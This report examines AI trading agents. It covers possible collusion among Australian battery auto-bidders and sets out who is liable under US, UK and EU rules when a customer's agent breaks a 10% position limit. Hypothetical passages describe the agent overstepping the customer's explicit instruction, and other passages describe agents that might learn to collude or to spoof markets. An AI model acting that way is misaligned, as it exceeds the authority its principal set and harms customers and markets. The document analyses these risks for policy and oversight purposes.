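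The paper describes a "trilemma" for policymakers: waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may cost too much, and banning the software would give up its benefits. Sellers submitted well over a million bids in October 2021, or more than 100 for each five-minute interval. Inspecting the data an algorithm uses may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and retraining it as a test would be expensive for its owner.

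A ban could also weaken competition. Auto-bidders let small companies enter the market without a large trading team, and they help batteries and household devices respond to prices. If customers use less or home batteries supply more whenever the price rises, holding back power becomes less profitable. The staff therefore preferred to make it easier for new sellers to enter, encourage customers to respond to prices, and publish only the information that improves bidding. As an example, they suggested delaying the release of past bids, which would make price cuts harder to notice but would also make the market harder for outsiders to check.

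Existing contracts offer some protection, because a generator that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains nothing on that output when the market price rises. According to the paper, this protection could fade as contracts expire and new ones reflect the higher prices.

The industry disputes the comparison with pricing algorithms. Fluence says the technology in today's bidding systems is fundamentally different from the systems the paper cites. The objection is reasonable for an optimiser that takes a price forecast as given, because such an optimiser cannot punish a rival. It is weaker if the software learns how its own bids affect prices, or if many competitors rely on the same forecasts.

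WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* argues that the focus on collusion misses a larger benefit, which is that batteries run by bidding software reduce the dominance of a few large generators. That benefit depends on who controls the batteries, and RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that the established companies own or control many of the new ones.

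The same article found no overt evidence of collusion between battery auto-bidders. When batteries set the price in the June quarter of 2025, it averaged $478 per MWh, almost double the average a year earlier and nearly three times the average when gas plants set it. But batteries save their energy for the most expensive hours, so a high average is not by itself a sign of collusion. Energy Consumers Australia's *Open market monitoring project* (2026) describes a $185,000 grant to researchers at the University of New South Wales, who are developing methods and public tools to look for collusion in bidding data.

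## Who is responsible for what the agent does?

Regulators who suspect auto-bidders of colluding have to decide whom to hold responsible, and the same question arises when a single agent makes a bad trade in a small account. In the US, brokers' terms require the customer to bear the loss, and it is unsettled whether securities law requires the broker to bear any of it. British and European rules place clearer duties on authorised financial firms, but they protect people much less if their agent comes from an AI company outside financial regulation.

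### One unwanted trade

Suppose a US customer puts $5,000 into an agentic account, connects an agent from an AI company and switches off per-trade approval. The customer tells the agent to buy shares in small companies that supply the AI industry, with no more than 10% of the money in any one company. The agent also reads a stock-picking service that the customer pays for. One morning the service wrongly reports that a small company has won a huge contract, and the agent buys $3,000 of its shares. By evening the service has corrected the report and the shares have fallen 40%.

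The customer has lost $1,200. If the agent had kept to the 10% limit, it would have bought $500 of the shares and lost $200, so the other $1,000 of the loss comes from breaking the instruction. If the customer had written only "don't put too much in one company", it would be hard to show that the agent broke any instruction.

The customer usually can't undo the purchase, because the seller did nothing wrong and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow cases, such as when the price was far from the market price. Otherwise, the customer can only seek compensation, and each party they could claim against has a defence.

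| Party | Contribution to the loss | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Switched off approval and put the 10% limit in a prompt, not in software | The agent disobeyed a clear instruction |
| Broker | Accepted the order | The order was ordinary and came from the right account |
| AI company | Supplied a model that ignored the limit | It sells a general-purpose model, not financial advice |
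| Stock-picking service | Published the false report | It sends the same report to every subscriber and placed no order |

### What the customer agreed to

Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places the orders. Customers must monitor their positions and make sure the agent works as intended, and Robinhood takes no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. Robinhood also says on its product page that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents that customers connect.

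US contract law broadly supports the first part of this. A contract that software makes on someone's behalf can bind that person even if nobody reviewed it, so a customer can rarely get out of a trade by saying the AI did it. The arrangement also makes some sense, because the customer chose the agent, wrote the instruction and could have kept approval on, while the broker saw only an order for $3,000 of shares and couldn't have known about the 10% limit.

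Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. Roberts reports that the company compares an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is fair for an agent that only makes suggestions, but less so for one that places orders, which a friend does not normally do.

The comparison is weaker still for Robinhood's built-in agents, because the company selects the models on offer and runs the software around them. In DXAP, appearing in the platform's top-three list raised purchases of an asset by about 75%. A broker that designs a similar list would influence what customers buy, even if another company's model makes the final choice.

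Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees who tested a version of the company's agent before release, so the terms for customers may differ. Testers agree that the agent carries out strategies that they "configure and authorize". That is a good description of an agent that follows a fixed rule, but someone who asks only for growth has not configured a strategy.

Testers also accept in the agreement that when the agent trades alone, they may not see information that a broker would normally show before a trade, including quotes and disclosures, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". The service for customers' own agents raises a similar problem. One of its tools simulates an order and returns warnings to the agent, but with approval switched off, the customer may never see them.

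Robinhood excludes liability for testers' investment losses and sends disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. But it does so only as far as the law allows, and US securities law voids any agreement to waive a broker's legal duties. A customer's claim therefore depends on what those duties are.

### What US law requires of the broker

Under the market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must check orders before they reach it. Its systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010 and brought its first case under it against Knight Capital, whose $2 million limit was not connected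 to the software that sent its orders.

The rule would probably not help the customer in the example. An order for $3,000 of shares is ordinary in size, and the account held enough cash to pay for it. The SEC wrote the rule to protect markets and brokers from runaway orders, not customers from poor investments. The rule may not apply to the customer's own broker either, because retail brokers often pass orders to larger trading firms, which then deal with the exchange.

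Brokers also have a duty to supervise under FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. The duty mainly covers the firm's own staff and activities, which don't include an agent that a customer connects. A built-in agent is closer to the firm's own activity. *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, argues that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once its AI can act as well as write.

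Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment or strategy. This duty would help the customer most, but it does not apply to a broker that only carries out orders, because that broker makes no recommendation. Investment advisers, who are paid for advice on securities, have a broader and continuing duty to put their clients first.

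| Service | Who chooses the shares | Must the provider act in the customer's interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading app | Customer | Not for trades the broker did not recommend |
| Customer's own agent | Agent from an outside company | The broker's position is no, and the AI company's duty is unclear |
| Broker's built-in agent | Agent inside the broker's software | The broker's position is no, but the argument for yes is stronger |
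| Managed portfolio | Registered investment adviser | Yes |

Robinhood offers all four. Its managed portfolios come from a subsidiary registered with the SEC as an adviser. It also has a separate AI assistant that can carry out some transactions, but the *Cortex Agreement* covering that assistant states that it gives no advice or recommendations. If two customers used these services to choose their shares, only the one with the managed portfolio would clearly have an adviser with a legal duty to choose well.

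Such a declaration does not settle the matter, because regulators look at what a service does. They consider whether a message would reasonably lead the customer to trade, and how closely it fits that customer. An agent that reads someone's whole portfolio and then picks shares for it is highly tailored. But this is better evidence that somebody gave advice than of who gave it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. It predicts that the SEC will answer case by case through enforcement, which could take years.

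### The letter to the SEC

Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman on June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its platform to agents. They argued that people who trade on a registered platform reasonably expect its long-standing protections, and that calling an agent a third-party tool makes it unclear whether those protections still apply. They also objected that AI companies have so far operated largely outside securities regulation while their systems make or enable important investment decisions.

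The letter contains 13 questions. One is whether using an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including those on best interest, supervision and record-keeping. Others cover when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, what liability developers have, and whether the SEC has required safeguards such as position limits, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. The last is whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

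Foster and Sherman also asked the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which the agency withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to remove the effect of such conflicts when they use predictive technology with investors. The concern applies to built-in agents because a broker that earns more when customers trade more has a reason to design an agent that trades often.

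The signatories mostly asked questions and did not accuse any broker of breaking the law. They wanted written answers by July 31. At the end of September, Roberts said it was still unclear who would be legally liable for an agent's mistakes.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more direct solution, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). He wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that autonomous agents act like fiduciaries, who must by law put someone else's interests first. The fiduciary requirement would give the customer in the example a clearer claim, but software has no money of its own, so a company would still have to pay for any breach.

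### The AI company and the data service

The customer could instead complain to the AI company, whose model broke a clear limit. The first obstacle is that AI companies' consumer terms typically cap their liability at a small amount. If the cap were a year's payments on a $20 monthly subscription, the customer could recover at most $240 of the $1,200. If the agent is built into the broker's service, the customer may have no contract with the AI company for that service, because the broker buys access to the model.

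Suing the AI company for negligence or a defective product is also difficult. US courts generally restrict such claims when the only harm is lost money, with no injury or property damage. The customer would have to show that the model caused the loss, although the same model may work properly with a different prompt or tool. The AI company also has little control over the operating layer that someone else built around its model.

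The stock-picking service made a factual error, but US law treats publishers leniently. A genuine publication that gives every reader the same information does not have to register as an adviser. The service would be closer to an adviser if it tailored its picks to each customer or sent orders straight to the customer's account. Anyone who planted the false contract news to push up the share price would have committed fraud, but the customer would first have to find that person.

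Suppliers can also sell add-ons that change how an agent behaves. In the terms for its employee test, Robinhood says it approves outside "skill packs", which may contain data, tools or instructions, but does not independently verify their content. Users could therefore trust an approved pack more than they should.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent breaks the law than when it loses money. Suppose an agent learns to place large orders, wait for the price to move and then cancel them. This is spoofing, which US law defines by the intent to cancel. LexBlog points out that the customer may not have known about the tactic and that software may have no intent in the legal sense. The US futures regulator has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but it is unclear how those cases apply to an agent that developed the tactic itself.

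Robinhood's test terms make the user fully responsible for manipulative trading "regardless of whether you intended it". A contract can settle which party pays, but a prosecutor still has to prove intent. In some cases, an agent may therefore distort a market without anyone having committed the offence of market manipulation.

### FINRA's advice and whom it binds

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists risks that fit the example closely. Agents may exceed their authority, lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, expose sensitive data, or pursue a badly designed goal in ways that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions, restrict its behaviour and decide where a person should review what it does.

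In a January 2026 post, Ruppert repeated the list and named agents that execute trades as one of six types that brokerage firms were starting to explore. The post states that it creates no new requirements. The suggestions on agents are not binding. FINRA's existing rules bind its member firms whatever technology they use, but they do not bind an AI company that is not a member.

FINRA went further in its next report, published on December 7. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

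A broker that applied this advice to its customers' agents would have to close its agentic trading service. FINRA was probably thinking of agents that firms use in their own operations, since its earlier guidance was about those. One reason to be stricter with a firm's internal agent is that it might reach thousands of accounts, while a customer's agent can trade in only one. Still, a broker could follow the advice by keeping its own agents from trading while inviting customers to let theirs trade.

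### The United Kingdom: the firm and its managers

If the same trade happened in London, the FCA's rules would place duties on the broker whether or not it had recommended the shares. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial goals. Harm from an agent ignoring its instructions is foreseeable, particularly if the broker supplied the agent. The customer would still have to accept ordinary investment risk, so the $1,000 beyond the limit would be easier to claim than the first $200.

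The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026, setting out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time.

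Under the UK's accountability rules, a named senior manager is responsible for each important area of a firm. If a breach occurs there and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the FCA can fine or ban them.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who bring their own agents. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. This goes significantly further than terms under which the broker does not supervise the agent at all. But working out what an agent may do does not guarantee that it will stay within those limits, and the FCA has left firms to find the method.

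The guidance for consumers is more practical. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance, and encourages people to check, before something goes wrong, which protections apply. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) also reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits.

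A provider can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology company. If its agent gives financial advice or arranges investments, it may need the FCA's authorisation. Telling the agent only to seek growth could make this more likely, because that gives the agent a lot of discretion, and UK law also regulates managing other people's investments with discretion. The provider could argue that customers are using software to manage their own money. An agent that starts outside the rules may also come under them when its developer adds a feature.

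### The Mills Review

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) examines these rules for the FCA, drawing on 140 written submissions, and concludes that the overall framework remains sound. Respondents wanted to know how to apply the existing rules as their systems became more autonomous. They did not ask for a different framework, and no firm argued that the rules on senior managers' accountability should change.

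The review finds more serious problems at the boundary of regulation. A general-purpose chatbot may give someone highly personal suggestions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity, while an authorised firm that wants to offer the same help faces restrictions. About 26% of consumers in the FCA's research trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realised that formal routes to compensation would not apply.

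Mills warns that a customer's one-time consent may not be enough when an agent goes on to make thousands of small decisions, and that harm may occur before the customer knows about it. The review recommends a "trusted agent protocol", a shared way to establish which customer an agent acts for and what authority it has. Its framework for agents includes limited permissions that the customer can withdraw. If the protocol had carried a 10% limit in a form the broker's software could read, the broker could have blocked the $3,000 order.

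The four regulators for finance, competition, data protection and communications are now working on the subject together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In April, the forum warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), set out how existing laws apply to personal agents. In November, the four wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026).

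### The European Union: rules written for trading firms

The EU has had detailed rules on automated trading since 2018, under a law called MiFID II. The law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. A trading agent that doesn't need a person to approve each trade fits this definition well, whether or not it uses a language model.

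An investment firm that trades this way has to test its algorithms before using them and again after substantial changes. It must set limits on the price, value and number of orders, and its staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The UK kept a version of these rules after it left the EU.

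These duties would have been very useful at Knight Capital, but they apply to investment firms, not to an individual using a chatbot to trade $5,000. The rules also cover firms that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange, but an ordinary online broker usually doesn't provide it. If the broker supplies and runs the agent, the argument that the broker itself is trading algorithmically is stronger.

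Testing would be difficult even for a firm that accepts the duty, because a customer can change an agent's strategy completely with one sentence. A conventional algorithm changes when the firm changes its code. The firm could test that its order limits always hold, but it could not test every customer instruction in advance.

European rules on customer protection may matter more. A firm that gives personal recommendations, or manages a client's portfolio at its own discretion, must check that its choices suit that client. A firm that only carries out a customer's order for ordinary listed shares does not have to. In copy trading, an account automatically repeats another trader's orders. In its 2023 guidance, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, treats this as portfolio management when the customer does not have to act on each trade.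 By analogy, a broker that runs an agent with an outcome objective might be managing a portfolio, although the analogy is weaker if the customer brings the agent.

ESMA told firms in 2024 that they remain responsible under these rules when they use AI to serve retail clients, including AI bought from others. Trading is not among the uses in finance that the EU's separate AI Act lists as high-risk, which are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the Act left unclear how the EU would treat agents in finance.

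### Three questions about the same trade

The table compares the regimes for the example, in which the customer brought the agent and the broker only accepted the order.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person be able to intervene? | The firm with market access must control its order checks, but nobody has to approve each trade | Firms need real-time control of their own systems, but nobody has to approve each trade | Firms that trade algorithmically need live monitoring and a kill switch, but nobody has to approve each trade |
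| Must someone record the decision? | The broker must record the order, and FINRA only suggests logging what an agent did | The broker must record the order, and should know what the customer authorised | The broker must record the order, and firms that trade algorithmically must keep further records |
| Who compensates the customer? | Probably nobody, unless an arbitrator finds that the broker broke a duty | The broker if it was at fault, but usually not an unauthorised AI company | The broker if it was at fault, under each country's national law |

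The UK offers the easiest route to compensation. A customer can take a complaint about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the firm to pay. EU countries must also provide ways to settle complaints against investment firms, but the rules on damages vary by country. In all three places, the schemes that protect customers when a broker fails do not refund losses from bad trades.

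New EU rules on defective products won't cover a purely financial loss like the one in the example. From December 9, 2026, they treat software, including AI, as a product, but they cover only injury, damage to property and lost data. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

The outcome may depend on records, because to claim the $1,000 the customer has to prove that the 10% limit was in force and that the agent had seen it. The broker's record shows only an order for $3,000 of shares. The instruction and the agent's reasoning are stored in the customer's chat history or by the AI company, and none of the three regimes clearly requires anyone to keep them when the agent is the customer's own. By contrast, an Australian battery owner has to give a reason each time its software changes a bid.

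A built-in agent makes the evidence easier to find. Robinhood, for example, logged prompts, outputs and actions during its employee test. But the company that might have to pay also holds the evidence, so the customer needs a right to see it.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

Regulators and firms have good arguments for keeping the current rules. FINRA's rules and the Consumer Duty do not depend on the technology, so they apply to agents without a new law. Detailed rules for today's agents could be out of date within a year; more than 20 leading models came out while Mills was preparing the review. The firms that made this case have an interest in avoiding new duties, but they also asked for clearer guidance, which would make it harder for them to claim to have misunderstood the rules.

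People who see gaps in responsibility mostly worry about customers who connect a chatbot to a brokerage account. A bank that uses an agent to manage its own money has a regulator, named managers and capital to pay for mistakes. The brokerage customer deals with two companies, and each can say that the other, or the customer, made the decision. LexBlog compares this to the dispute over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are liable for what people do with it, which years of litigation did not settle.

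Both views can be right, because the existing rules work best when a regulated firm runs the agent and worst when the customer brings one, which is how agentic trading at Robinhood began. The move to built-in agents could therefore improve customers' legal position, since a broker would find it harder to describe software in its own app as someone else's tool. But if courts accept the comparison with asking a friend, the move could leave customers worse off, because many more people would be using agents that nobody is legally responsible for.

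Regulators could prevent some of the harm without settling who is liable. They could require any broker that accepts orders from agents to offer a cap on the share of an account held in one company, and to block orders that would exceed it. With a 10% cap, the agent in the example could have bought at most $500 of the shares, and the customer would have lost $200 instead of $1,200.
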